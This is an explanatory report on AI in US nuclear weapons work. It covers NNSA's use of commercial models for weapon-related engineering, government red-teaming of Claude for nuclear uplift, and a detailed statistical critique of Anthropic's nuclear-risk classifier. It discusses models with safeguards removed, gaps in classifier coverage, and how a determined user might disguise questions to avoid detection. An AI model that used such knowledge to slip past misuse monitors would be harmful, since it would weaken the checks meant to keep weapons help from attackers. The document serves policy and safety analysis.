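The announcement describes a cloud for classified weapons work but names no AI model, so it does not document any use of Claude or o3 for that work. With NNSA's approval, a developer could now, in principle, use the cloud to offer a model to every site and update it regularly, instead of delivering a copy to each laboratory as OpenAI did at Los Alamos.

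Williams, the head of NNSA, seems to want something like this. At an Amazon event that week, he compared AI to a river, with industry in the middle, where the current is fastest, and isolated government systems drifting towards the bank. He said that cloud software keeps pace with industry "and the same has to be true for AI", according to FedScoop. He described his own job as running "the dark side" of the Genesis Mission, while others at the department brought companies into it.

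### Aires Tide

Aires Tide is the most detailed public example of the weapons laboratories designing something with AI. It is a flight test vehicle with no warhead, a cone about 11 feet long that carries instruments to measure the heat and vibration a nuclear weapon would undergo on the way to its target. Its function falls under stockpile stewardship, but officials value it mainly as a trial of a method they could use for new weapons.

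#### What the AI did

Engineers gave the computer specifications for the vehicle and its payload, and it produced thousands of initial options. Simulations on Livermore's El Capitan supercomputer narrowed these down. The engineers and the AI model then refined the design over several rounds, and people made the final choice, as Williams wrote in War on the Rocks.

Daniel Turner, who led the project at Sandia, gave the example of an engineer who wants to hold a payload in a certain place without letting it overheat. The AI would run simulations, compare the results and present several options. Without it, an engineer might spend 99 percent of the time setting up the simulations, Turner said in SIGNAL Media's *Turning the Tide in AI Mechanical Engineering*.

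Williams called the vehicle's principal designer "another machine", but Sandia National Laboratories' *Aires Tide, a new concept for fast-tracked flight tests* describes a smaller role for AI. It says that AI tools designed the internal shape and structure, including the position of sensors and power connections, and helped researchers improve the vehicle's resistance to heat and stress. This is serious engineering work, but less than designing the whole vehicle.

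#### Which model it was

Williams wrote that the laboratories used "a frontier commercial AI model", but didn't name it. SIGNAL Media listed "OpenAI Version 3" among the project's tools, which almost certainly means o3. That fits Williams's description of an industry team that spent most of a year at Los Alamos loading its model onto Venado, since o3 is the model that the laboratory announced there. Only SIGNAL Media documents OpenAI's involvement, and it got the model's name slightly wrong. It also listed an AI-specific computer called ANATO, so o3 may not have done all of the AI work.

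Williams said that the model came with guardrails "specially configured for national security use cases", which suggests that the laboratories' version responds differently from the public one to at least some requests. He did not explain what the developer had changed, or whether the model would help with a nuclear component as readily as it helped with a test vehicle.

#### What the laboratories printed and tested

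The laboratories 3D-printed the fuselage in Inconel, a heat-resistant alloy of nickel, chromium and iron. They printed it as seven nested rings in a stack 18 inches high, which took less than six days. Workers then separated the rings and assembled them into the full cone.

NNSA announced that scientists had conducted two successful flight tests of Aires Tide in May 2026 by dropping it from 32,000 feet over Utah. SIGNAL Media reported that they dropped smaller versions from a balloon, and the team recovered one of the two. Sandia said the one it dropped on 19 May was half-scale. The full-size vehicle went on display on the National Mall in Washington, and neither NNSA nor Sandia mentioned flying it.

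A drop from that height is also much slower than the flight of the warhead that the vehicle will eventually have to imitate. Even without air resistance, an object falling 32,000 feet would reach only about 440 metres per second, while a long-range missile's warhead re-enters the atmosphere at around 7,000. The drops could show that the vehicle was stable and that its sensors worked, but not that the design would survive re-entry.

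#### The claims about time and cost

NNSA said it developed Aires Tide 15 times more cheaply and seven times faster than with traditional manufacturing. Sandia said the work took five months, from October 2025 to March 2026, instead of about two years, which is closer to five times faster. NNSA didn't explain its higher speed figure, which may refer to a narrower part of the process. Williams wrote that flight test vehicles normally cost $1–2 million each and estimated "perhaps a tenfold reduction in cost per flight test". If NNSA's cost figure is right, a vehicle would cost roughly $70,000 to $130,000.

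Turner said the laboratories had data from earlier projects to support the comparison, but they haven't published it. It is also hard to tell how much of the saving came from AI, because printing all seven pieces at once saved a lot of time and money and would have done so for a vehicle designed without AI. A fair comparison would need two teams with the same printer, only one of which used AI.

NNSA also presented Aires Tide as the first tangible demonstration of the Genesis platform. But Sandia dates the project's start to October 2025, the month before President Trump launched the Genesis Mission, so some of the project's speed must have come from computers and methods the laboratories already had.

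Sandia described the vehicle as a concept demonstrator that it did not intend to put into production. But it said Aires Tide pointed to a future in which engineers could create new weapons systems far faster and at far lower cost.

### Williams's case for using AI to build weapons

Williams's September 2026 essay goes furthest in connecting AI with new warheads. He writes that the Genesis platform would "improve warhead designs, discover new strategic materials, and accelerate production timelines". He also wants weapons "beyond the program of record", meaning outside the government's current plans. He calls these weapons "tailored" and "bespoke", and hopes to field them quickly enough to influence adversaries' decisions.

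Williams argues that complicated weapons have historically required rare engineering talent and a lot of money. His example is the Tallboy, a British Second World War bomb that could penetrate deep into the ground. It depended on the skill of one engineer, Barnes Wallis, and on expensive materials and precise machining. Aires Tide needed neither an engineer of Wallis's skill nor expensive materials, so Williams thinks the same approach could make nuclear weapons development faster.

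The comparison leaves out the hardest part of warhead work, which is designing the nuclear explosive. Aires Tide is a metal shell with instruments inside, and its designers could test it by dropping it from a balloon. A new nuclear explosive involves plutonium under extreme conditions, and its designers couldn't detonate one to check their work. An AI model that is good at arranging sensors in a cone may or may not be good at designing a nuclear explosive. Williams doesn't claim that any model has designed part of a warhead, and his sentence about improving warhead designs is a statement of intent.

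Williams also responds to the fear that AI could start a nuclear war. He separates the design and construction of warheads, where he thinks AI "can be used virtuously", from decisions to use them, "which are reserved for the President alone". Lin, who has no stake in the programme, agreed in Scientific American that nobody in government is proposing to let AI launch weapons, so Williams seems right on this point.

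But some of NNSA's planned uses fall between building a weapon and deciding to fire one. A forensic system that identified the country behind an explosion would strongly influence the president's decision, even though a human would still make it. Faster design could also affect decisions about use. Williams expects rivals who see the United States producing new weapons quickly to stop seeking an advantage with new weapons of their own. They might speed up their own programmes instead, and he gives no evidence that they won't.

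## How government specialists test Claude for nuclear weapons risk

NNSA specialists began questioning Claude about nuclear weapons more than a year before OpenAI's o3 went into use on Venado. They wanted to find out whether someone else could use Claude to build a weapon, rather than to use it for their own work. Wendin Smith, the official who spoke for the project, was responsible for counterterrorism and counterproliferation at NNSA, not for its warheads.

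### How a test works

Anthropic supplies a Claude model, which NNSA staff use in a computing environment cleared for Top Secret information. Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (November 2024) reported that Anthropic believed this was the first use of a frontier model, one of the most capable available, in such a setting.

The tests have to take place in a secure setting because the conversation itself can become classified. A specialist's question may reveal which detail of a weapon matters most. A correct answer from Claude may be Restricted Data even if Claude worked it out from public text.

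Anthropic used its partnership with Amazon Web Services to prepare Claude for government use. A 2013 partnership with the intelligence agencies had led Amazon to build clouds for secret and top secret data, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported. The tests therefore probably ran on an Amazon cloud, although Anthropic hasn't named the system. It is also unclear how the testers handled Restricted Data. NNSA had not yet authorised a commercial cloud for that material, and permission to hold Top Secret information doesn't automatically cover it. The testers may have had a special arrangement, or they may have kept weapon data out of their prompts and compared Claude's answers with it elsewhere.

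Anthropic's *Progress from our Frontier Red Team* (2025) explains that the government did the red-teaming itself because information about nuclear weapons is uniquely sensitive. Anthropic contributed methods it had developed for finding and reducing other weapons risks, and NNSA adapted them to nuclear weapons. Neither has published the adapted methods, but they may resemble Anthropic's biology tests, in which specialists hold long conversations with Claude about the problems someone building a weapon would face, and graders compare plans that people write with and without Claude's help.

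Anthropic often gives its biology testers a "helpful-only" version of Claude, which lacks the training that makes the ordinary version refuse harmful requests. Anthropic has not said whether NNSA receives this version. This matters for interpreting the tests, because a specialist who questions the ordinary version may learn only that it refuses.

NNSA then assesses the answers and gives Anthropic only what the company calls "high-level metrics and guidance". Anthropic might learn, for example, that a new model did better than the last one in some broad area, without seeing the questions or learning which answers were right. NNSA later gave the company something more specific, the list of warning signs that the nuclear-risk classifier is based on.

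### When the tests began and which models they covered

In its system cards, the documents it publishes about the abilities and risks of new models, Anthropic dates its formal partnership with NNSA to February 2024. But when it announced in February 2025 that it would join a testing event at the national laboratories, it dated the first evaluation in a Top Secret environment to April 2024. Axios also reported that NNSA had been red-teaming Claude since that April.

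The simplest explanation for the two-month difference is that the two sides reached an agreement in February and the specialists started work in April. This doesn't fit perfectly, because Anthropic wrote in August 2025 that it had "partnered" with NNSA the previous April, but the difference matters little.

Only two of the models NNSA has tested have been publicly named. The specialists started with Claude 3 Sonnet and moved on to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, in a pilot programme that was due to run through February 2025. Both models were already available to the public at the time. Anthropic had released Claude 3 Sonnet in March 2024, a month before the tests began, and NNSA was still testing Claude 3.5 Sonnet in November, five months after its release. Unless NNSA also had earlier access that nobody has reported, its tests could not have delayed either release. By contrast, the US and British government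 institutes that test AI models for safety had examined some of Anthropic's models before deployment.

The tests continued after the pilot was due to end, and Anthropic described them as ongoing in March and August 2025. The partnership also survived the change of president. Axios had wondered whether such partnerships would, since President Biden had directed the Department of Energy and other agencies to test AI in classified settings. The partnership's position has been less certain since February 2026, because President Trump's order against Anthropic led the department to review all its uses of the company's technology, as Exchange Monitor's *Nuclear Security & Deterrence Monitor Vol. 30 No. 9* reported.

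### What the system cards disclose

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 is more than 200 pages long, but its section on nuclear and radiological risk is a single paragraph of about 110 words. In it, Anthropic writes that it runs no nuclear evaluations of its own, that NNSA evaluates its models, and that Anthropic does not publish the results. The paragraph is nearly identical to one Anthropic published in 2025 in the card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.

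A 2026 card still reported the partnership, but it appeared in the same month as the president's order and doesn't show whether the tests continued afterwards. In both cards, Anthropic refers to NNSA evaluating "our AI models" in general and doesn't state that the specialists had tested the model it was releasing, so a reader of the 2026 card can't tell whether anyone at NNSA had used Opus 4.6.

The biology sections show how much more Anthropic can disclose when it controls the test. In one trial for the 2025 card, groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. People with only the internet averaged 25 percent, while those who also had Opus 4 with its safeguards removed averaged 63 percent. Anthropic calculated an uplift of 2.53 times. It had decided beforehand that anything up to 2.8 would keep the risk acceptable and that 5 or more would create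 significant additional risk. Critics can use these details to object that the groups were small or the limits arbitrary, but Anthropic has published nothing about the nuclear tests that is specific enough to criticise.

Anthropic determined that Opus 4.6 does not cross the capability threshold it calls CBRN-4, which concerns substantial help to a moderately resourced state's programme for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. All the test results that the card gives for this threshold are about biology, and Anthropic writes that it relies on partners for the rest. NNSA may well have reported reassuring results, but the public has to take that on trust.

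In March 2025 Anthropic wrote that its models fell short of the level at which they would substantially raise risks to national security. But it discussed only cybersecurity and biology in any detail and gave no separate finding for nuclear weapons.

NNSA has good reasons for keeping its questions and Claude's answers secret, since together they could amount to a list of what a weapons-builder needs to know. But Anthropic could presumably disclose which models NNSA has tested, when, and whether the safeguards were switched off, without revealing anything about a weapon. Publishing the dates and model names for the 2024 tests doesn't seem to have caused any harm.

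Anthropic told Axios in 2024 that it planned to share its findings with scientific laboratories and other organisations so they could run their own tests. It could do this without publishing the findings, because developers have private channels for sharing them. One is the Frontier Model Forum's *AI-Nuclear Workstream*, which brings AI companies together to develop a common understanding of nuclear threats and how to evaluate models for them.

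### What OpenAI and Amazon have tested

OpenAI tests its own models for nuclear and radiological risk, and describes these tests in its system cards as limited to unclassified information. OpenAI can therefore run and grade them without the government's help and publish the results, which makes them easier for outsiders to check than NNSA's tests. But they are less informative about the worst possibilities, because they measure only how well a model handles unclassified material. A high score would show that the model knows the public literature, which is a reason to investigate further. A low score would be more reassuring, since a model that struggles with published physics is unlikely to work out anything secret. Neither score would directly show whether the model could produce a correct answer that is classified.

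Amazon hired Nemesys Insights, a private contractor that assesses the national security risks of AI, for its first Nova models, which it released in December 2024. According to Amazon (2025), the firm started with exercises on how people outside any government might acquire or use illicit nuclear or radioactive material. In one scenario, violent extremists obtain and use cobalt-60, a radioactive isotope. In the other, a group acquires highly enriched uranium and moves it across borders.

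Eight experts with operational and technical knowledge worked in two teams, spending six hours building and refining plans for the two scenarios. Nemesys then evaluated the model's answers to set prompts and ran uplift studies. Amazon gave no scores or conclusions. It also did not say whether one team worked without the model, the comparison that would show uplift. Even with that comparison, two teams and two scenarios would produce at most four plans, and one unusually good planner could easily account for any difference between them.

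Neither scenario requires anyone to design a nuclear weapon. Cobalt-60 can contaminate an area but cannot produce a nuclear explosion, and the uranium scenario ends with the group transporting the material. This probably explains how a private contractor could run the exercise, since smuggling routes and the weaknesses of storage sites are sensitive but mostly aren't Restricted Data. Obtaining the material is usually considered the hardest step for a terrorist group, so Amazon was testing something important, but the exercise did not test whether Nova would help design the bomb itself.

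### Khlaaf's objection about training data

Heidy Khlaaf, the chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute and a specialist in nuclear safety, thinks that Anthropic's nuclear safeguards are "security theater". According to the institute's summary of her reasoning, a language model's abilities depend on its training data, so if Anthropic never trained Claude on nuclear secrets, Claude has none to reveal and the classifier is pointless. She was discussing the classifier, but her argument applies equally to the tests that led to it. If NNSA's specialists asked Claude for secrets that weren't in its training data, its failure to supply them would show only that Anthropic hadn't trained it on them, which was predictable without the tests.

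She is probably right that Claude has not seen many nuclear secrets. Anthropic says it trained Opus 4.6 on public web pages, private data from other companies, material from paid contractors, conversations from users who opted in, and data it generated itself. Its web crawler does not enter pages that require a password. Some classified details may have leaked onto the open web, but there is no sign that Anthropic deliberately collected them.

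A model may not need secret data to produce secret information. In 1976 a Princeton undergraduate, John Aristotle Phillips, designed a nuclear weapon on paper using only public sources, and the government classified his work. *AI “Born Secret”?*, a post on the blog of Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, uses his case to argue that AI developers could plausibly run into the limits of the law on nuclear secrets. If a physics student could combine public facts into something the government considered secret, a model that has read far more physics might be able to do the same. Testing Claude is the obvious way to find out whether it can.

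The Phillips case also supports Khlaaf to some extent. A model that could only repeat what Phillips did would be little help to a good physics student, who could already do it. It might help people who know less physics, but they would still have only a design on paper and no uranium or plutonium.

Anthropic published its general case for the testing with the classifier, not as a reply to Khlaaf. That case doesn't depend on Claude having seen any secrets. Anthropic points out that the same physics underlies reactors and weapons, so a model that is useful for nuclear engineering already has some of the relevant knowledge. As models become more capable, Anthropic wants to check regularly whether they can provide dangerous technical help. On this view, a test is worth running even if it finds nothing, because a later model might be able to provide such help.

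This seems a good answer to the claim that testing is pointless, but a weaker one to the charge that it is for show. Even if the early models were very unlikely to know anything dangerous, it was reasonable to test them, but finding nothing would then reveal little about Anthropic's safeguards. Anthropic has not publicly claimed that NNSA found nothing, but it has cited the partnership in its system cards as evidence of its "commitment to rigorous third-party testing", and readers can't judge how rigorous the tests are.

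### What a negative or positive result would establish

If Claude gave NNSA's specialists no useful help, that would be evidence about one version of Claude, given the questions and time the specialists had. The evidence would be fairly strong if they used a version that tried to answer and got things wrong, but much weaker if the ordinary version refused, because someone else might find a way around the refusals.

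A negative result also goes out of date. Anthropic reported in March 2025 that Claude had gone from below the level of leading experts to comfortably above it on a virology troubleshooting test in one year. Nuclear weapons work may be different, since much less of it is in the public literature, but whatever NNSA learned about Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 2024 is weak evidence about the models Anthropic released in 2026.

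A positive result would be harder to explain away. If Claude gave a correct answer about a classified detail reliably enough to rule out a lucky guess, that would show it can produce such information, whatever Anthropic trained it on. Khlaaf's argument implies that this shouldn't happen, so the result would be strong evidence against it.

It would not prove that Claude gives dangerous uplift, though. Specialists can recognise the one correct answer among ten, while a terrorist might pick a wrong one. Experts who tested Opus 4.6 on biology found that it presented plausible and implausible ideas with similar confidence, which would make that choice harder. Anthropic treats some of its own tests as suitable only for ruling out a dangerous ability, so doing well on one of them does not by itself show that a model has crossed a capability threshold. To decide whether a model has crossed one, Anthropic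 looks for consistent, reliable performance on harder tasks, and then its chief executive and the officer responsible for its scaling policy make the decision based on all the evidence.

A positive result would also be hard for Anthropic to act on. NNSA could not tell the company which answer was correct without disclosing the secret, so Anthropic would have to fix a problem it wasn't allowed to see. It could make Claude more cautious about the whole subject, but then Claude would also refuse students and reactor engineers. To restrict only dangerous conversations, Anthropic needed a description of them that NNSA could lawfully share.

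## How the nuclear-risk classifier was built and what its test results show

NNSA supplied that description as a list of risk indicators, which are signs that a conversation may be about developing a nuclear weapon rather than about nuclear energy, medicine or policy. Anthropic used the list to build the nuclear-risk classifier, which labels nuclear-related conversations with Claude as concerning or benign. When Anthropic announced the classifier in August 2025, the company was already running it on some of Claude's traffic.

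### From a list of indicators to a classifier

An indicator can be much less sensitive than the knowledge behind it. A customs officer can learn which combinations of goods to stop at the border without learning how to assemble them. Similarly, NNSA could tell Anthropic what a worrying conversation looks like without revealing which of Claude's answers about weapons were correct. Anthropic hasn't published the indicators, presumably because people could use them to try to avoid detection.

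Anthropic compares the classifier to an email spam filter. Its policy and safeguards teams built the classifier from the list, then tested it on hundreds of prompts they had generated, some concerning and some benign. They shared the results with NNSA, which checked whether the classifier's scores matched the label each prompt should have had. Anthropic revised its approach based on NNSA's feedback and repeated the process. Anthropic hasn't said how many rounds this took or which round produced the figures it published.

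Some press reports went further than Anthropic in describing what happens to flagged conversations. Salem (2025), in *NNSA teams up with AI company on tool*, wrote that Anthropic would block concerning conversations, and Semafor wrote that the tool can block them. Anthropic's account says that the classifier identifies concerning conversations in real time as part of a system for monitoring misuse, and that a second system reviews the ones it flags. Semafor also gave conversations about building nuclear reactors as an example of "concerning" ones, although NNSA meant the indicators to leave discussions of nuclear energy alone.

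Anthropic can tolerate more false alarms because the classifier flags conversations instead of blocking them. If it blocked them, every false alarm would interrupt work such as coursework or reactor design. A false alarm that a second system clears uses a little computing time, and the user may never know about it.

### Why the tests used synthetic conversations

NNSA and Anthropic each had good test material that they couldn't show the other. The NNSA specialists' conversations with Claude could be classified, and Anthropic needed to keep its users' conversations private.

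Synthetic data, meaning invented examples that resemble real ones, avoided both problems. NNSA gave Anthropic example prompts that it could share, and Anthropic generated hundreds of test cases from them. NNSA could then check the classifier's labels without reading anyone's private conversations, and Anthropic could build the test without seeing classified information. An Anthropic spokesperson said the company generated the prompts to protect privacy, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*.

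Synthetic data also made up for the rarity of real attempts to get help with a nuclear weapon. Anthropic hasn't published the share of nuclear-related conversations that are concerning, but if it were 1 in 1,000, for example, finding 200 concerning examples in real traffic would require searching about 200,000 such conversations.

Invented examples tend to be clearer than real ones. Anthropic acknowledged that its test data consisted of clear examples of harmful and benign exchanges, and that real traffic was "more complex and surprising". A useful classifier must score well on clear cases, but a good score on those doesn't show how well it handles ambiguous ones.

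### What the test figures show

FedScoop reported that the test used more than 300 synthetic prompts. Anthropic published three results:

- The classifier detected 94.8 percent of the concerning prompts.
- It flagged none of the benign prompts, so it had zero false positives.
- It labelled 96.2 percent of all the prompts correctly.

In the first result, the classifier missed 5.2 percent of harmful conversations. Its false-positive rate in the test was zero. Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* originally reported the 5.2 percent as the share of benign conversations that the classifier labelled harmful, which Axios later corrected.

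Anthropic didn't say how many of the prompts were concerning, but the three results are enough to work it out. If *p* is the concerning share, the classifier got 94.8 percent of that share right and all of the rest:

0.948*p* + (1 − *p*) = 0.962

This gives *p* = 0.038 ÷ 0.052, or about 73 percent. Because the published figures are rounded, the true share could be from about 71 to 75 percent. In a set of 300 prompts, about 220 would be concerning and 80 benign, and the classifier would have missed 11 or 12.

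The 96 percent accuracy figure means less than it seems to, because accuracy depends heavily on the mix of examples. A classifier that flagged everything would have scored 73 percent on this test. On real traffic, where concerning conversations are rare, one that flagged nothing would be more than 99 percent accurate. The other two figures are therefore much more informative.

The detection rate and the false-positive rate of zero also come from small samples. With about 220 concerning prompts, the true detection rate could plausibly be from 91 to 97 percent. The false-positive rate is even less certain, because it comes from only about 80 benign prompts. A classifier that wrongly flagged 3.7 percent of benign conversations would still have about a 5 percent chance of flagging none of 80 (0.963<sup>80</sup> ≈ 0.05). The test result is therefore compatible, at the usual 95 percent confidence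 level, with a false-positive rate of up to about 3.7 percent.

Even this calculation favors the classifier because it treats the prompts as independent. Anthropic generated them from a smaller set of examples, so many may resemble one another. Axios also reported that Anthropic used synthetic prompts to train the classifier as well as to test it, while Anthropic mentioned only testing. If Anthropic used the same prompts for both, or revised the classifier until it did well on a fixed set, the published scores would overstate how well the classifier handles new conversations.

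None of this is unusual for a preliminary test, which is what Anthropic called it. But about 80 benign prompts are too few to support Anthropic's statement that zero false positives suggested the system "would not flag legitimate educational, medical, or research discussions". Anthropic would have needed about 3,000 benign prompts with no errors to show, with the same confidence, that the false-positive rate was below 0.1 percent.

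### Why rarity makes false alarms matter

A false-positive rate of 3.7 percent would have meant about three false flags on the test set. In real traffic, benign conversations vastly outnumber concerning ones, so even a small error rate can produce more false flags than correct ones.

Under the same assumption that 1 in 1,000 nuclear-related conversations is concerning, a set of 100,000 would contain 100 concerning conversations and 99,900 benign ones. The classifier would flag about 95 of the concerning ones. At a false-positive rate of 3.7 percent, it would also flag about 3,700 benign ones, so only about 2.5 percent of its flags would be correct. At a rate of 0.1 percent, it would flag about 100 benign ones, and about 49 percent of its flags would be correct.

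The assumed rarity matters as much as the error rate does. This table gives the share of flags that would be correct, with detection held at 94.8 percent:

| Assumed share of concerning conversations | 3.7% false-positive rate | 0.1% false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 21% | 91% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2.5% | 49% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.3% | 9% |

The real false-positive rate may be well below 3.7 percent, the highest rate that fits the test result. But the result fits both columns, so we can't determine from it whether most of the classifier's flags are right or nearly all of them are wrong.

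A classifier whose flags are usually wrong can still be useful. If 1 in 1,000 conversations were concerning, the classifier would, in the worst case, flag about 3,800 of 100,000 conversations, including 95 of the 100 concerning ones. A company with automated tools can manage to review 3,800 conversations. But it would be a serious mistake to treat a flag alone as good evidence that a user was trying to build a weapon.

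### What happened on real traffic

In August 2025 Anthropic described the classifier as an "experimental addition" that monitored a percentage of Claude traffic. It reported that the classifier worked well on this traffic, but did not give error rates, the number of flags or the percentage of traffic monitored. It offered two anecdotes as evidence, one about false alarms and one about correct detections.

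The false alarms came when events in the Middle East drew attention to nuclear weapons, and the classifier flagged some conversations that were only about the news. Anthropic didn't name the events, but the timing suggests it meant the Israeli and American strikes on Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025. These errors show that the real false-positive rate is above zero and can change with the news, so a rate Anthropic measured in a quiet month might not hold during a crisis.

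Anthropic caught these errors with a second stage called hierarchical summarisation, which reviews several flagged conversations together. The extra context made it clear that the conversations were harmless discussions of current events. A single question about enrichment may be ambiguous, but if many people start asking similar questions in the week of an air strike, they have most likely read about it.

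A second stage can greatly improve the figures in the table. Suppose, for illustration, that it cleared 95 percent of the false flags and kept 95 percent of the correct ones. In the case where 2.5 percent of the first-stage flags were correct, about 33 percent of the remaining flags would be correct. It would also miss about five more of the 100 concerning conversations. Anthropic hasn't published the second stage's real error rates, so nobody outside the company can do this calculation accurately.

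The correct detections were of prompts from Anthropic's own red-teamers, who were testing Claude with deliberately concerning requests and didn't know the classifier was running. This is better evidence than the synthetic test in one respect, because the testers couldn't have fitted their prompts to the classifier, even unconsciously. But Anthropic didn't say how many prompts the testers sent or whether the classifier missed any. Professional testers may also write more obviously dangerous prompts than someone trying to hide a real attempt to build a weapon.

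Anthropic gave no example of the classifier catching a real attempt at misuse, possibly because there were none to catch. Without such an example, the public record can't show how well the classifier would do against a real attempt.

#### How much traffic it covers

A classifier can only detect concerning conversations in the traffic it scans. If Anthropic ran it on a random 10 percent of traffic, for example, a detection rate of 94.8 percent would mean catching about 9.5 percent of all concerning conversations. Someone developing a weapon would probably need many conversations, which raises the chance of detection. At the same 10 percent coverage, a project that took 20 concerning conversations would have about an 86 percent chance of being flagged at least once, assuming each conversation is independent. The actual share of traffic scanned is not public, and Anthropic may have raised it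 since 2025.

Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, reported that Anthropic's classifiers for biological weapons were switched off for 133 million exchanges with contractors. An accuracy test would not have revealed this gap in coverage, because it measures only how well classifiers label the conversations they are given.

### Who checks the indicators

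People outside NNSA and Anthropic can't see the indicators, so they have to trust the officials who wrote them. NNSA also supplied the example prompts for the test and checked the classifier's labels. The test therefore measures how closely the classifier agrees with NNSA, not whether NNSA's judgments about risk are correct.

The list could be too narrow. If NNSA left out some route to a weapon, its example prompts probably left it out too, and the classifier could score 94.8 percent while missing that route completely. NNSA had to write the list at a classification level Anthropic could see, and some indicators may be so specific that sharing them would reveal secrets. NNSA would have had to omit those or make them vaguer. Neither NNSA nor Anthropic has said whether NNSA did this.

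The list could also be too broad. NNSA's definition of a concerning conversation might follow what the government classifies more closely than what is dangerous, and plenty of classified information would be of little use to a terrorist. The classifier might then flag the ordinary work of a historian of the Manhattan Project or a researcher estimating the size of a foreign arsenal. Anthropic says the indicators treat discussions of nuclear policy as benign, which is some reassurance, but readers can't check how the classifier handles borderline cases.

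This matters more if a flag can have consequences for the user. *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) says that Anthropic, "where appropriate", gave authorities intelligence about the misuse it disrupted. The company hasn't explained when, if ever, a nuclear flag would lead it to contact the government.

There is no evidence that NNSA's list of indicators is bad, and it is hard to think of anyone better qualified to write it. If Anthropic's staff had guessed at the indicators themselves, their list would probably have been worse and no easier for outsiders to check. Publishing NNSA's list would make it less effective, so a more practical option would be for specialists with security clearances who work for neither NNSA nor Anthropic to review it and write their own test prompts. Anthropic could also publish the number of flags and the share that reviewers confirmed, without saying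 what triggered the flags.

A classifier could help identify someone trying to build a weapon even if Claude's answers were useless to them, so Khlaaf's objection that Claude has no nuclear secrets to reveal is a separate matter.

### Whether other developers adopted it

Anthropic presented its work with NNSA as a "blueprint" for other AI companies and promised to share it through the Frontier Model Forum. Axios listed Amazon, Meta, OpenAI, Microsoft and Google as the forum's other founders. An Anthropic spokesperson told FedScoop that other companies could easily implement the tool.

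That may be true of the software, but the indicators are harder to pass on. It's unclear whether Anthropic is allowed to give them to a competitor. In its announcement, Anthropic referred to other developers building similar safeguards "in partnership with NNSA", which suggests that each might need its own arrangement with the agency.

The Frontier Model Forum's *Research Update* (2026), published five months after Anthropic's announcement, mentions classifiers in half a sentence as one of several safeguards developers could apply, and links to Anthropic's account. It doesn't report that any member had adopted the method. It lists shared ways of testing models for nuclear risks as possible future work, to be done without sensitive or classified information.

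By then the forum had chosen to concentrate on how AI might help someone steal nuclear material or sabotage a nuclear facility, a different problem. It worked on this with the Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation, a research organisation. Lackner and Kara (2025) give the centre's account of the work in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Security Governance*. They think a non-state group might be able to build a crude nuclear device from public information, so its main obstacle would be getting the material. Developers can study how to protect the material without discussing weapon designs, which avoids much of the secrecy that made Anthropic's project so difficult.

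A classifier like Anthropic's is less suited to this problem. The forum found it difficult to separate harmful nuclear knowledge from threats to infrastructure in general. Planning a theft would involve working out how to get past guards, barriers and computer security, which also protect many other kinds of site. Indicators of weapons development might not cover that planning at all. The forum suggested that strengthening security at nuclear sites might deserve more attention than the abilities of AI models.

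If Lackner and Kara are right about the main obstacle, Anthropic's classifier guards against the less important part of the terrorist threat. It could matter more against a state that already has nuclear material and engineers and wants help with the design, but such a state might be better at disguising its questions.

No other company is reported to have copied the method, but this is only weak evidence that none has. The Frontier Model Forum publishes its nuclear work only after experts have reviewed it for information that could help an attacker, so Anthropic may have shared its approach privately. Other developers may also have built their own nuclear classifiers without describing them.

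### The classifier in 2026

Anthropic's August 2025 announcement and the longer technical post accompanying it remain the main public account of the classifier. No later detection rate or false-positive rate appears to be public, and it isn't clear whether Anthropic still considers the classifier experimental. Claude has changed a great deal since then, and people now use it for longer and more complicated tasks, so the classifier may need new tests beyond the short synthetic exchanges it did well on in 2025.

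Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic safety hiring targets nuclear and bio harm* that Anthropic was still recruiting analysts in July 2026 to keep its AI from helping anyone build nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. The hiring suggests that the company doesn't expect automated tools to do the job alone.

Anthropic's September 2026 report on misuse covers activity that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. The report groups its cases into seven areas, which include biological misuse and conventional weapons development but not nuclear weapons. It therefore adds no public evidence that the classifier has stopped anyone. The classifier may still have caught something, because Anthropic chose the most notable and novel cases for the report and might keep a nuclear case secret at the government's request.

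President Trump's February 2026 order against Anthropic's products shouldn't have forced the company to switch off the classifier, because Anthropic runs it on its own service. Keeping it up to date could be harder. Anthropic can retrain the classifier on new kinds of conversation by itself, but it would need NNSA to revise the indicators or check new labels. Neither Anthropic nor NNSA has said whether that work has continued since the order.

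## What the developers' own rules say about nuclear weapons

Anthropic's classifier flags possible misuse of Claude, but it doesn't determine which models the company may release or what its customers may do with them. AI developers set the first limit in capability thresholds and the second in usage policies, and the two are easy to confuse.

A capability threshold concerns what a model can do, while a usage policy concerns what customers do with it. Someone who asked a chatbot from 2020 to design a bomb could have broken a ban on weapons development even though the chatbot was no help. A model could also cross a nuclear threshold before any customer had asked it about weapons. A company can therefore drop its nuclear threshold and still forbid customers to develop nuclear weapons, or exempt one customer from the ban without changing the threshold.

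### How OpenAI's nuclear threshold disappeared

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) put nuclear weapons in one category with chemical, biological and radiological ones, usually shortened to CBRN. OpenAI rated each model for the whole category on a scale of four levels:

- **Low:** the model is about as useful as a textbook or search engine.
- **Medium:** it makes existing experts better able to create a known threat.
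- **High:** it lets an expert develop a novel threat, or lets someone with basic training, such as an introductory university course, create a CBRN threat.
- **Critical:** it lets an expert develop a highly dangerous novel threat, lets anyone create a known one, or can complete the whole engineering process without human help.

OpenAI promised not to deploy a model whose risk was still rated above Medium after safeguards, and not to continue developing one still rated above High.

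These levels classify users by skill, regardless of nationality or employer, so the framework exempted no state. But a model that helped a government's experienced physicists build a nuclear bomb might have rated only Medium, because the bomb is a known threat, and OpenAI could then have released the model. OpenAI reasoned that experts already know a great deal, which limits how much risk a model adds.

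Even then, OpenAI was more worried about biological and chemical weapons. It wrote that letting people with basic training create CBRN threats would require drastic action, "especially for biological and chemical risks", because the materials are easier to get. It still tested for nuclear risk under this framework. For o1, the model it later offered to Los Alamos, OpenAI recruited nine specialists in radiological and nuclear topics. They learned how the four levels worked, then questioned a version of o1 that OpenAI had not trained to refuse dangerous requests.

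#### The change of April 2025

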